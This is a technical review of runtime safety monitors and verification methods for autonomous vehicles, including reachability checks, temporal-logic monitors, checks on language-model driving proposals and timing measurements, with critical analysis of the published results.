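Another objection, raised in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022), is that the method requires a path to avoid the whole reachable set, and so to be safe in every possible future, although only one of them will happen and the car will see which. In the paper's example, a fast car is trying to overtake a slow one in the neighbouring lane. The slow car might stay in its lane or change to the other, so within a few seconds its reachable set fills both lanes and the fast car has to stay behind. A human driver knows that the slow car can't block both lanes at once.

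Da therefore plans a strategy, which contains a separate path for each possible future. Each path must be free of collisions in its own future, and two paths may differ only after the car has had time to notice that their futures differ. If the sensing delay is 0.3 seconds, the overtaking car must follow the same path in both futures until 0.3 seconds after the slow car begins to drift. Da proves that a car following such a strategy does not collide if the real future is among those considered.

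In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) allow for reactions differently. They calculate backwards from collisions to find every situation in which the other driver could force a crash whatever the car does. The car only has to stay out of these situations. This backward reachable set is much less restrictive than the forward sets described so far, and it does not assume that the other driver obeys the law. Finding the set takes a lot of computation, so they do it before the drive, for one pair of vehicles, and look up the answers on the road.

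Both alternatives require the car to keep sensing its surroundings. Da acknowledges that if the car loses its sensors after making a plan, only a fixed path that avoids all the reachable sets is safe. A fail-safe trajectory is such a path, at least if the car can still steer, brake and track its own position. The extra caution therefore protects against sensor failure, which a reactive strategy does not cover. A car could use a reactive strategy in normal driving and keep a fail-safe trajectory for emergencies, but it could then not attempt any overtaking manoeuvre for which no fail-safe trajectory exists.

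More recent work tries to make the sets smaller or faster to compute. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses reachable sets learned during the drive. These can be smaller than sets that cover everything a lawful driver could do, but a driver who has been calm so far may still brake hard. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) uses a neural network to speed up the set-based check of a control command. The guarantee holds only if the sets include every state that a vehicle can reach.

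### A worst-case verdict and a probability

A worst-case check treats a movement with a one-in-a-million chance the same as one with a one-in-two chance. If a neighbouring car can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², it could cross a 3.5 m lane in under a second, and the check has to allow for this even though hardly anyone drives that way. A probability calculation would give such a swerve almost no weight and let the autonomous vehicle overtake.

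But the worst-case check is sometimes the more lenient of the two. In the parking study by Al-Nuaimi and colleagues, the planned path had a probability of 0.252 of bringing the vehicle within 1 m of a pedestrian who was about 10 m away. A worst-case check that considered only that pedestrian would let the vehicle continue for another cycle, because at 5 mph it needs a gap of only about 2.2 m to stop in time. The probability covers the whole path, whereas the worst-case check covers only the next short stretch and a way to stop after it, so a path can pass the check even if it might become unsafe later.

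According to Leung and colleagues, planners that rely on probabilities can't ensure safety alone because they don't strictly rule out a collision, their models may represent rare but dangerous behaviour badly, and their calculations are often too slow when someone does something unexpected. A worst-case check, by contrast, doesn't show which of two safe plans is more likely to get the car through the junction without stopping. Pek and Althoff therefore use both kinds of prediction. The ordinary planner chooses a path based on what other road users will most likely do, and the safety layer approves only the part of that path that leaves the car a safe way out if they do something else.

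## Simulator experiments with traffic-rule monitors and language-model drivers

A car that stays stopped at a green light can pass a collision check and still break a traffic rule. Like many traffic rules, this one requires the car to respond to an event within a certain time. Researchers mostly test monitors for such rules in closed-loop simulation, where each action of the driving software changes its next simulated sensor readings. They also use it for drivers built on language models, whose decisions nobody can prove correct in advance.

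### A green light and a ten-second limit

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, give this rule as an example:

always( green light and nobody with priority ahead → eventually within 100 steps, speed > 0.5 )

Each step is one control cycle of a tenth of a second, so whenever the light is green and the way is clear, the car must be moving faster than 0.5 m/s within ten seconds. The formula is written in signal temporal logic, whose basic statements compare a changing quantity, such as speed or distance to a stop line, with a fixed number.

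The rule comes from Chinese traffic law, which *LawBreaker* (2022) turned into formulas. The article on traffic lights does not state how quickly a car has to move off, so *LawBreaker* chose a limit. Its formula also makes no exception for conditions that change after the light turns green. If the way is clear for two seconds and a pedestrian then steps onto the crossing and takes ten seconds to cross, a car that waits for the pedestrian violates the formula.

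Signal temporal logic can also measure how close a car is to breaking a rule. This number is the robustness score. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, give the example of a 90 km/h speed limit and a car that reaches at most 85 km/h, which scores 5. A score of zero or less counts as a violation. More complex formulas combine the scores of their parts:

- "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.
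- "Always" takes the lowest score at any time, and "eventually" takes the highest score within its time limit.

If the car at the green light reaches 3 m/s within ten seconds, the "eventually" part of the rule scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If it only creeps forward at 0.4 m/s, that part scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

The score mixes units, since one part of a formula may be in metres and another in metres per second. Traffic-light colours are encoded as numbers, so the score can also depend on which numbers the programmer chose.

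Sun and colleagues built REDriver to correct planned paths in Apollo, an open-source driving platform, before they reach the controller. In one example, the car is 44 m from a stop line and the light will be red in eight seconds. The planned path puts the car 8.15 m before the line after six seconds and 0.75 m past it after eight. REDriver finds the first point on the path where the score drops below a threshold, here at six seconds. It then identifies the variable that would raise the score most and moves that point back by 7.7 m.

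The rest of the path stays the same, so the car is still due to be past the line after eight seconds. It would have to cover 16.6 m in the last two seconds, at almost twice the planned speed. Later cycles have to correct the remaining points. Sun and colleagues accept such inconsistencies because they treat Apollo's planner as a black box. In their simulations, REDriver significantly reduced violations of Chinese traffic laws.

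### Turning a time limit into a state to avoid

A robustness score describes one predicted future. To calculate how likely a violation is, Wang and colleagues first turn the time limit into a countdown:

| What happens in this cycle | Countdown |
|---|---|
| The light is red | idle |
| The light turns green, the way is clear, the car is stationary | 100 |
| The car is still stationary | 99, then 98, and so on |
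| The car starts moving | idle |
| The countdown is at 0 and the car is still stationary | violation |

The violation state is permanent. The requirement that the car move within 100 steps can now be checked as "the car never reaches the violation state", which is a standard question for a model checker. Every cycle at a clear green light starts a new ten-second limit, but one countdown is enough because the oldest limit always expires first and moving off satisfies all of them.

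As printed, the countdown allows one cycle more than the formula. The extra cycle makes no practical difference when the limit is 100 cycles, but it could matter for one of the red-light rules, which has a limit of only two.

### Learning a Markov chain from 30 drives

Wang and colleagues had Apollo drive each test scenario 30 times in a simulator. In every control cycle they recorded a few facts based on the car's speed, the colour of the light, and the distance and relative speed of the nearest vehicle. Each combination of facts is a state of a Markov chain, and they estimated the probability of moving from one state to another from how often this happened in the recordings. They then combined the chain with the countdown. For a limit of 100 cycles, this gives up to 103 versions of each state: one idle, one for each number from 100 to 0, and one for the violation.

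During the drive, PRISM calculates the probability that the car will never reach the violation state. ProbGuard raises an alarm if this probability falls below a threshold.

In an invented example, a stationary car at a clear green light starts moving in each cycle with probability 0.02. With n cycles left, the probability that it moves in time is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 0.87 at the start of the countdown and falls below 0.7 with 5.9 seconds left, 0.5 with 3.4 seconds left and 0.3 with 1.7 seconds left. A higher threshold therefore gives an earlier warning but also flags more cars that would have moved in time.

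The example also shows a weakness of Markov chains. The model gives the car the same chance of starting in every cycle, however long it has been standing, whereas a real car that hasn't moved for nine seconds probably has a problem.

### Warning times and false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in seven scenarios in which Apollo broke a rule, and compared it with REDriver. The green-light rule was not among the rules tested. The table gives the average warning time in seconds:

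| Rule broken | ProbGuard, threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | REDriver, threshold 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 0 | 15.84 |
| Stop at red light (1) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |
| Stop at red light (2) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.53 |
| Stop at red light (3) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 5.04 | 8.04 |
| No collision (1) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
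| No collision (2) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| Stop in traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The thresholds mean different things. ProbGuard's are probabilities of staying safe, while REDriver's are robustness scores.

Wang and colleagues also ran ProbGuard on safe drives from six scenarios, including pedestrian crossings and lane changes. It raised false alarms on none of them at a threshold of 0.3, 75 per cent at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7. The longest warning in the table, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that raises the alarm on every safe drive, so a program that always raised the alarm would do at least as well.

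This leaves 0.3 as the only usable threshold of the three. The headline figure of 15.84 seconds is the best of seven results at that threshold, and three of the seven are under a second. Wang and colleagues count all seven as successful predictions, including one that came only 0.01 seconds ahead, which is a tenth of a control cycle and too short for a car to do anything useful. Even 0.34 seconds is very little, since a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds to stop.

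With ProbGuard's threshold at 0.3 and REDriver's at 1.2, REDriver warned earlier in three scenarios: the second and third red lights and the first collision. Wang and colleagues don't report REDriver's false alarms on the safe drives, so it is unclear which program is better at the same false-alarm rate. REDriver's 15.84-second warning at the yellow light may be a false alarm that happened to come before a real violation. If the code numbers of neighbouring colours differ by 1, the yellow-light rule can score 1 just because the light is not yellow, and that score is low enough to trigger a warning at the threshold of 1.2.

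ProbGuard only issued warnings in the driving experiments, so the experiments don't show whether a warning helps Apollo avoid the violation. Wang and colleagues did test interventions on a simulated household robot. Stopping the robot whenever its probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe outcomes from 40.63 to 2.60 per cent, but also reduced task completion from 59.38 to 10.42 per cent.

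### Why 30 drives are too few for a guarantee

ProbGuard's method comes with a statistical guarantee. With enough recorded drives, the calculated probability is within ε of the true one with a confidence of 1 − δ. Wang and colleagues calculate that an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes between 185 and 1,016 drives per scenario. The lower figure matches Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for estimating a single probability:

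n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε² = ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 185

With n = 30, the same inequality gives an error of up to 0.25. If the model puts the probability of staying safe at 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, which is enough to cross all three thresholds. Wang and colleagues say they chose a small number of drives to test whether the warnings are useful in practice, and do not claim the guarantee for these models.

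A stronger guarantee would cover many properties at once, but it needs far more data. A car's recorded state has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of staying the same from one cycle to the next, so the model depends on rare changes that are hard to estimate. The number of samples required increases with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors grow, and this factor is between 10⁷ and 10⁸ for the driving models.

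To avoid this, Wang and colleagues give up the stronger guarantee and use the recorded frequencies directly. Any change that never occurred in the 30 drives then has a probability of zero in the model, even one that could happen on a real road, such as a pedestrian turning back halfway across if none did so in the recordings. More drives would reduce this problem, but neither guarantee covers errors from the choice of recorded facts or from the Markov assumption.

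The probabilities also depend on which scenarios the researchers record. In a left-turn scenario designed as a stress test, the model estimates a collision risk of 47.15 per cent for a slow-moving car even when no road user with priority is ahead. That figure may be right for this scenario, but it is not a reliable estimate for an ordinary left turn.

### Checking each action a language model proposes

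A model checker can search the parking agent's list of rules for contradictions. Because a language model has no such list and may also refer to a lane that doesn't exist, *SanDRA* checks each of the model's proposals instead of verifying the model itself.

In each decision cycle, the software describes the road, the weather and the surrounding vehicles in words. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, returns three pairs of actions, such as "accelerate" and "change to the right lane", ranked from best to worst. The software translates each pair into temporal logic, so that "accelerate" becomes "always, acceleration is above 0.2 m/s²". It then computes the car's reachable set under this formula and removes every state in which the car could overlap with another road user. If no states remain at some point in the planning period, the software rejects the pair and tries the next one. If it rejects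 all three, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

In one example, a car approaches a junction at 7.7 m/s and the passenger has asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice, to accelerate into the right lane, fails because the car's reachable set becomes empty after 2.4 seconds, when the vehicle ahead blocks every remaining position. The second choice, to change lanes at the same speed, also fails. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, passes the check. When the software adds German traffic rules, the third choice fails too. The car is already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, so it has to use the fail-safe trajectory.

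The software slightly overestimates the car's own reachable set, which has the opposite effect from overestimating where other vehicles could be. If this enlarged set is empty, the car has no safe way to carry out the action. A non-empty set doesn't guarantee that a safe path exists, so a trajectory planner still has to find one.

*SanDRA* compares this system with DiLu, a language-model driver with a memory of past situations, in a simple motorway simulator. The three traffic settings were four lanes with moderate traffic, four lanes with denser traffic, and five lanes with denser traffic.

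| | Runs without a collision | Share of steps using the fallback | Distance in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93 / 53 / 77% | none | 117 / 95 / 102 m |
| Check against others' most likely movements | 83 / 73 / 83% | 6.5 / 6.8 / 7.3% | 114 / 94 / 99 m |
| Check against all possible movements | 100 / 100 / 100% | 3.8 / 7.4 / 7.9% | 114 / 89 / 86 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100 / 100 / 100% | 25.9 / 26.9 / 25.8% | 86 / 70 / 72 m |

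The second row shows that a check that considers only what other drivers will probably do is hardly better than none, and in the first setting it did worse than DiLu. The improvement comes from the worst-case prediction, not simply from adding a check.

Each run lasted only six seconds, so with ten starting situations per setting and three repetitions, each row represents about nine minutes of driving. Ninety runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of about 3 per cent per run, even if the repetitions were independent. The simulator also has no emergency manoeuvre, so the researchers used a stronger version of its "slower" action as the fallback. The experiment therefore tests the checks on GPT-4o's proposals but not a verified fail-safe trajectory.

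The traffic rules cause most uses of the fallback. Many runs start with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it has to brake hard to create a legal gap. One of the rules forbids abrupt braking without a reason, but its formula counts every fail-safe action as justified. Passengers might still find the braking unjustified if it happens a quarter of the time.

The language model's contribution is also unclear. There are only twelve possible pairs of actions, and checking them all took less time than waiting for GPT-4o to answer. The model chooses among the actions that pass the check, so a fair test would compare its choices with those of a simple ranking rule using the same check.

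### Comparing a model's reasons with its planned path

Some driving models generate explanations for their decisions. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, takes camera images and generates a sentence about what the car should do and why, together with a path for the next 6.4 seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) uses the sentence as a specification for the path. If the sentence describes a lane change but the path stays in the lane, a monitor raises an alarm. The model generates a new specification each time it plans, so nobody has to write one beforehand.

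The weakness is that the specification may be wrong. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of sentences and paths in a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and judged by hand whether each sentence was true to the scene, safe and logical. A third of the sentences failed. Most of these misdescribed something, such as by calling a vehicle "ahead" when it was in the next lane. Sentences passed more often for following another vehicle (40 of 52) than for changing lanes (16 of 42).

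Among the 100 reliable sentences, 26 did not match the path. Such mismatches are hard to detect automatically because a path's raw coordinates can be misleading on a curved road. In one case, the model's stated plan was to nudge left around a bin, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading. The car did move left relative to the lane, but the road itself curved right. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the monitor the path's position within the lane as well as its raw coordinates, and used another AI model to check whether the path matched the sentence.

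They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of mismatches found with the share of alarms that are correct. A simple monitor that matches phrases to types of movement scored 0.38. Judges given raw coordinates scored between 0.56 and 0.62, and judges given lane positions scored between 0.65 and 0.82. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 alarms on paths that did match.

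A path can fail to match the model's sentences and still be safe. Of the 100 paths with reliable sentences, 9 were unsafe, and 7 of these did not match their sentences. The monitors with lane positions found all 7, but they also raised between 18 and 38 alarms on the 91 safe paths. A simple monitor that raises an alarm when another road user is within two seconds' reach found 4 of the 9 unsafe paths, with 33 false alarms. Reading the model's reasons therefore seems to add useful information, although 9 unsafe paths are too few for a precise comparison.

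A consistency monitor cannot be expected to catch the other two unsafe paths, because in those cases the car did what it had announced. Yu and colleagues also excluded the 50 pairs with unreliable sentences from the monitor tests, which left out 8 more unsafe paths. A real car would need to recognise unreliable sentences without human help. The tests used only recorded pairs, so no alarm changed how the car drove.

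### Finding another plan after rejecting one

When a monitor rejects a plan, the car needs an alternative. Braking is the usual one, but it doesn't get the car past a lorry parked in its lane. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks the paths proposed by an existing driving model and looks for another manoeuvre if it rejects them all.

The checker gives each path a score:

score = C × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

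C is 0 if the checker predicts a collision and 1 otherwise. P is 0 if the path comes too close in time to a pedestrian and 1 otherwise. D is 1 if the path ends in a lane, 0.5 if it ends on the hard shoulder and 0 if it ends off the road. T is 1 if there is enough time before any possible collision. E measures progress, and L is 1 if the path ends near the centre of a lane. A path passes if it scores at least 0.43.

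This check is much weaker than a worst-case proof. The checker predicts only one future for each vehicle, with constant steering and acceleration. A path can also pass with T = 0 if the danger comes from another vehicle, because good progress and lane keeping can still bring the score up to 7/12 (0.58).

If no path passes, Claude Opus 5, a model that can interpret images, is given the front camera's view and picks one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing on the left. The software tries different distances and speeds for that manoeuvre and checks each resulting path. If they all fail, the model is given the reasons and can choose again, up to three times in total. After that, the car brakes.

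The main test used 200 routes in the CARLA simulator, half of them altered to include something unexpected, such as animals on the road. The driving model SparseDriveV2 completed 63.4 per cent of the routes successfully on its own and 83.4 per cent with the full system. The researchers also added the parts one at a time:

| | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
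| With the checker | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection of surrounding objects | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with perfect knowledge of the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The checker alone prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car often stopped and didn't start again. The recovery manoeuvres got it moving, but led to almost three times as many collisions as in the row above. The version with the highest success rate under realistic detection is therefore not the safest. A smaller test on 34 routes shows the same conflict between safety and finishing routes. With a threshold of 0.84 instead of 0.43, there were no collisions, but 12 routes ran out of time instead of 2.

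*AutoAgent0* also reports a comparison with the safe-distance rules of RSS. SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 63.8 per cent of 160 of the routes alone, 55.6 per cent with RSS and 83.8 per cent with the full system. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RSS, because its braking command took effect only if it scored higher than the original path. In one scene with animals crossing, RSS issued a braking command, but the system kept the original path and the car later hit the animals.

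The most serious limitation is that the simulator pauses while Claude Opus 5 chooses a manoeuvre, which typically takes more than four seconds. A real car at 30 mph would travel more than 50 m in that time. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not demonstrate protection in real time.

### Perception errors and rare events

None of these simulations reproduces the errors that real sensors make on real roads. Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data are accurate. The last row of the table for *AutoAgent0* suggests that detection errors reduce performance by about 7 percentage points, but these errors occurred on computer-generated images. The researchers also trained two of the detectors on thousands of labelled frames from the same simulator, and they did not measure how much of the improvement came from this training. Low sun, dirty lenses and unfamiliar objects could cause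 quite different errors.

Simulators based on recordings of real drives are more realistic, but only near the route that the original car took. Yu and colleagues note that the images have visual faults when the simulated car leaves this route. The simulation is therefore least realistic when the car behaves most unusually, which is when a monitor is most needed.

Simulation also can't show how often a situation occurs on real roads, because researchers choose the scenarios. The 20-point improvement in *AutoAgent0* is the average of 11.7 points on ordinary routes and 28.3 points on altered ones, and it counts the two equally. Unexpected situations are much rarer on real roads, so the average improvement there would be closer to 11.7 points.

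The frequency of unsafe paths matters even more for false alarms. In the test by Yu and colleagues, 9 per cent of the paths were unsafe, and 7 of the best monitor's 25 alarms were for unsafe paths. If only one path in a thousand were unsafe and the monitor otherwise performed equally well, about one alarm in 250 would be justified. Alpamayo plans ten times a second, so if the monitor could keep up, it would raise around two false alarms every second. Requiring two alarms in a row would remove many of them, but in a trial with a smaller judge this also reduced the share of mismatches found from 88 to 60 per cent.

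## Measured latency and computing cost

In the *AutoAgent0* tests, the simulator paused while a language model chose a manoeuvre, which typically took four seconds or more. A real car keeps moving while its software computes. In 100 milliseconds it covers 0.22 m at 5 mph and 3 m at 30 m/s (67 mph). A vehicle that renews its decision ten times a second has to fit sensing, planning and checking into each 100 milliseconds.

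### A budget of 100 milliseconds

For the parking vehicle, Al-Nuaimi and colleagues report that PRISM took 36 milliseconds to check the planned path against the pedestrian and 19 milliseconds to check it against the other car. If PRISM runs the two checks one after the other, they take 55 of the 100 milliseconds in a reasoning cycle. Translating the agent's code into PRISM models takes a few more milliseconds. The agent and PRISM ran on one computer, while a second handled perception, planning, control and the simulation. The checks would probably take longer if everything ran on the same computer.

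The remaining 45 milliseconds are enough to check one more pedestrian, but not two. Both checks took about 0.029 milliseconds per state of the model, so a second pedestrian with a model of the same size would bring the total to 91 milliseconds, and a third to 127. The agent is also meant to compare several actions, and each action needs its own check against each road user. Comparing two speeds in the published scenario would therefore take about 110 milliseconds, longer than the whole cycle. Because the models are independent, separate processor cores could check them at the same time, and the agent would then wait only for the slowest check.

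It is unclear whether the 55 milliseconds include the time to build the models. Izzo and colleagues timed the two steps separately when they tested LISA on the mine-hunting vessel in 2016. On a laptop, PRISM needed about 38 seconds to build the model and about 2 seconds to answer a query. The model had two versions, with 157,072 and 270,268 states. If each state took as long to build, the two parking models would take between 270 and 460 milliseconds to build. This is a rough guide, because the larger LISA model had 70 per cent more states and took no longer to build. Izzo and colleagues suggest that building time depends more on the model's logical structure than on its size.

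PRISM was never late in the tests in Al-Nuaimi's thesis, which is somewhat reassuring. But a simulation can run more slowly than real time, which gives the software extra time to compute. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, used the same simulator, Gazebo, and found that it ran at 0.61 times real speed on average with two or three vehicles. At that speed, 100 milliseconds in the simulation take 164 milliseconds of real time. If Al-Nuaimi's simulation was similarly slow and his agent followed the simulated clock, PRISM had more time than it would have in a real car.

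### Storing the answers in advance

Wang and colleagues found that ProbGuard took an average of 100.79 milliseconds per check when monitoring Apollo, with a standard deviation of 16.96 milliseconds. Apollo's control cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, so the average check takes longer than a cycle. If the times are normally distributed, about 52 per cent of checks do. Wang and colleagues propose checking only every tenth cycle, or every 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. They argue that a delay of about 100 milliseconds is short compared with the time available to react.

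Whether one check a second is enough depends on how early the warning comes. At the only threshold that raised no false alarms, three of ProbGuard's seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, so a monitor that runs once a second could miss them. ProbGuard warned of one collision 0.34 seconds before it happened. A check that takes 0.1 seconds would have to start within the first 0.24 seconds of that interval to finish before the collision. With one check a second, this would happen about one time in four.

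In the tests with a household robot, PRISM took 430 milliseconds per decision on average, while all other steps together took less than one millisecond. Wang and colleagues therefore computed the probability for every state in advance and let the program look it up. This reduced the time to 13 milliseconds for models with 8 states, 28 milliseconds for 16 states and less than 50 milliseconds for 32 states. These times are long for finding one number in a table of 32, and they grow with the size of the table, so something other than the lookup probably accounts for most of them.

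The program can store the answers because ProbGuard's models, including the one for driving, stay fixed once the recordings are complete. The longest time limit among the tested traffic rules is 200 cycles, so each combination of recorded facts has up to 203 countdown versions. With 32 combinations, a table for driving would need only about 6,500 entries. Wang and colleagues describe stored answers only for the household robot, but the same method could probably save much of the 100 milliseconds on Apollo.

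The parking agent can't use this method, because it builds new models from the latest positions and speeds in every cycle. It can immediately model a pedestrian who has just stepped out from between two cars, but PRISM then has to calculate everything from the beginning. ProbGuard's table gives an answer much faster, but only for situations that its recorded facts can describe. LISA's approach lies between these two because it reuses one model. This avoids the 38 seconds of building, but each query still takes 2 seconds, or 20 of the parking vehicle's reasoning cycles.

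### SENTIL and a two-hour drive

Monitoring formulas on sensor data can be much cheaper than model checking. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, present a monitoring tool for probabilistic signal temporal logic, which adds probabilities to the logic used for the green-light rule. A requirement in this logic could be

P≥0.99 [ always within 10 seconds, distance ≥ d_min ]

or in words: the probability of keeping a safe distance for ten seconds must be at least 99 per cent.

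Before the drive, developers record sensor readings and the true values, and SENTIL fits a probability distribution to the errors. On the road, it uses this distribution to generate many possible signals from each reading. It calculates the formula's robustness score for each signal and counts how many scores are positive. If 985 out of 1,000 are positive, the estimated probability is 98.5 per cent, which is below the required 99 per cent.

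The number of samples determines both the precision of the estimate and the amount of computation. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 18,400 samples by Hoeffding's inequality, and that is barely enough to distinguish a probability of 0.99 from 0.98.

SENTIL saves time on "always" formulas by not rereading the whole time window. Suppose a formula requires the distance to stay above 5 m over the last three readings. Its score depends only on the smallest of the three. When a new reading arrives, SENTIL therefore deletes all earlier readings that are larger, since the new one is smaller and will stay in the window for longer. If the readings are 9, 7, 8 and 6 m, the stored list changes like this:

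| New reading | Stored list | Smallest in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 9 | 9 |
| 7 m | 7 | 7 |
| 8 m | 7, 8 | 7 |
| 6 m | 6 | 6 |

SENTIL also deletes readings that are too old for the window. The first entry is then always the minimum. Each reading enters the list once and leaves it once, so the average work per reading is the same for a one-second window as for a one-minute window. Quansah and Bonnah proved that this method always finds the correct minimum, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

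In a road test, SENTIL ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55, in the boot of an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle drove 87 km in two hours, in the city and on highways. New data arrived 85 times a second, which left 11.76 milliseconds per cycle to evaluate 60 formulas. SENTIL took 9.57 milliseconds on average and no more than 10.71 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cycles. The slowest of the 612,000 cycles took 11.09 milliseconds, so SENTIL never missed the deadline.

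This is the strongest timing evidence for any of these checks, because it comes from a long drive on a real vehicle and includes the time of the slowest cycle. It shows that the monitor ran fast enough, but not that it prevented any harm. SENTIL reported 23 violations during the drive, and Quansah and Bonnah don't say whether the vehicle reacted to them or how many were genuine. They also don't give the number of samples per formula, so the precision of the probabilities is unclear.

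The Raspberry Pi had little spare capacity. Based on the average cycle time, it could have handled 73 formulas of the same kind before missing the deadline, or only 63 based on the slowest cycle.

Quansah and Bonnah also tested SENTIL with Apollo in the CARLA simulator, where new data arrived every 2 milliseconds. SENTIL needed at most 1.83 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cycles, which they describe as well below the deadline. But the total delay between taking a sensor measurement and detecting a violation averaged 2.1 milliseconds, because the software also has to send and unpack the data. RTAMT, an older monitoring tool, needed 47 milliseconds for the same task, so it could process only 20 readings a second.

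### A reachability check that improves while time remains

Musau and colleagues use a one-tenth-scale model car that makes a new control decision every 50 milliseconds. Each time, the software computes where the car could be during the next second if it holds its current command. If this area overlaps an obstacle, a track wall or the predicted area of another car, a backup controller takes over.

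The check is an anytime algorithm. It first divides the next second into 10 steps and draws a box around all the positions the car could reach in each step. The boxes are larger than necessary, so if none of them overlaps anything, the command is safe according to the model. If time remains, the program halves the steps and repeats the check with 20 tighter boxes, then with 40, and so on. A later pass may approve a command that the first pass rejected only because its boxes were too large.

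In simulation, the check used an average of only about 15 milliseconds of its 25-millisecond budget, because the program starts another pass only if it estimates that the pass will finish in time. Each pass takes about twice as long as the one before, and so longer than all the previous passes together. The program usually stops after using more than half the budget, because the next pass would not fit in the time left.

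The estimate is sometimes wrong. In simulation, 2.6 to 2.8 per cent of checks exceeded the 25-millisecond budget, or about one every two seconds at 20 checks a second. Most of these overruns probably did little harm, because the budget was only half of the 50-millisecond control cycle.

The average was only about 10 milliseconds on the car's own computer, an NVIDIA Jetson TX2, which was lower than in the simulations, even though those ran on a laptop with a six-core Core i7 processor. Musau and colleagues attribute this to the real track being much narrower, so the program often found an overlap, and it ends a pass as soon as it finds one. The same check can therefore take a different amount of time when only the surroundings change.

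### The measurements side by side

The measured times in the table for the parking vehicle, the LISA vessel and the 2007 crash prediction are single published values rather than averages over many checks. For the model car, the longest time is the average of the longest times in 30 one-minute runs at 1 m/s.

| Check | Hardware | Size of the task | Mean time | Longest time | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
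| Parking vehicle, pedestrian | Core i7 computer | 1,238 states | 36 ms | not given | 100 ms, shared with next row |
| Parking vehicle, other car | same | 659 states | 19 ms | not given | 100 ms, shared |
| LISA vessel, building the model | Core i5 laptop | 157,072 / 270,268 states | 38.1 / 38.1 s | not given | none |
| LISA vessel, one query | same | same | 2.1 / 1.9 s | not given | none |
| Crash prediction with Markov chains, 2007 | laptop | 3.2 s ahead | 880 ms | not given | next sensor readings |
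| ProbGuard, driving | not given | model from 30 drives | 100.79 ms | not given | 100 ms |
| ProbGuard, household, PRISM query | not given | up to 32 states | 430 ms | not given | none |
| ProbGuard, household, stored answers | not given | 8 / 16 / 32 states | 13 / 28 / under 50 ms | not given | none |
| SENTIL, real drive | Raspberry Pi 4 | 60 formulas | 9.57 ms | 11.09 ms | 11.76 ms |
| Cruise-control enforcer | Core i5 laptop | five driving modes | 4.67 ms | not given | 1 s |
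| Reachability, simulated model car | Core i7 laptop | 1 s ahead | 14.86 ms | 28.36 ms | 25 ms |
| Reachability, real model car | Jetson TX2 | 1 s ahead | 9.36 ms | 31.60 ms | 25 ms |

Figures from different hardware are not directly comparable, and the studies also time different things. For example, PRISM appears to take 430 milliseconds for a household model with at most 32 states but only 36 milliseconds for a parking model with 1,238 states. Solving a model as small as the household one should take almost no time, so most of the 430 milliseconds was probably spent starting PRISM and loading the model. The parking figure may leave out these steps.

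SENTIL's results vary even more. On a 64-core server, it evaluated a simple formula on 100,000 recorded readings in about 8 milliseconds. On the Raspberry Pi, it averaged 0.16 milliseconds per formula for each new reading, about 2,000 times the server's time per reading. The formulas on the drive were more complex, some involved probabilities, and the data arrived one reading at a time.

The figure for the cruise-control enforcer, an average of 4.67 milliseconds, is the least informative for driving. Sarwar and colleagues tested a single 15-second sequence in which the controller issued one command per second. They conclude from the average that their enforcer is fast enough for systems that react at high frequency. The average would also fit easily into a 100-millisecond cycle, but 15 seconds of driving reveal little about the slowest cases.

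### What makes a check slower

PRISM's verification time depends heavily on whether road users have separate models or share one. A joint model of the pedestrian and the other car in the parking scenario could have up to 1,238 × 659 states, or about 816,000. At 0.029 milliseconds per state, PRISM would need up to 24 seconds, compared with 55 milliseconds for separate models. With a second pedestrian, the joint model could have a billion states.

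Clocks add to the difficulty. The vehicle and each moving object have their own clock, so even the model with a single pedestrian contains two. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues note that the problem is EXPTIME-complete with two or more clocks, so in the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model's description, whatever algorithm is used. Some models can still be checked quickly, as the small parking models clearly are, but a fast result for one scene does not guarantee a fast result once another pedestrian is added.

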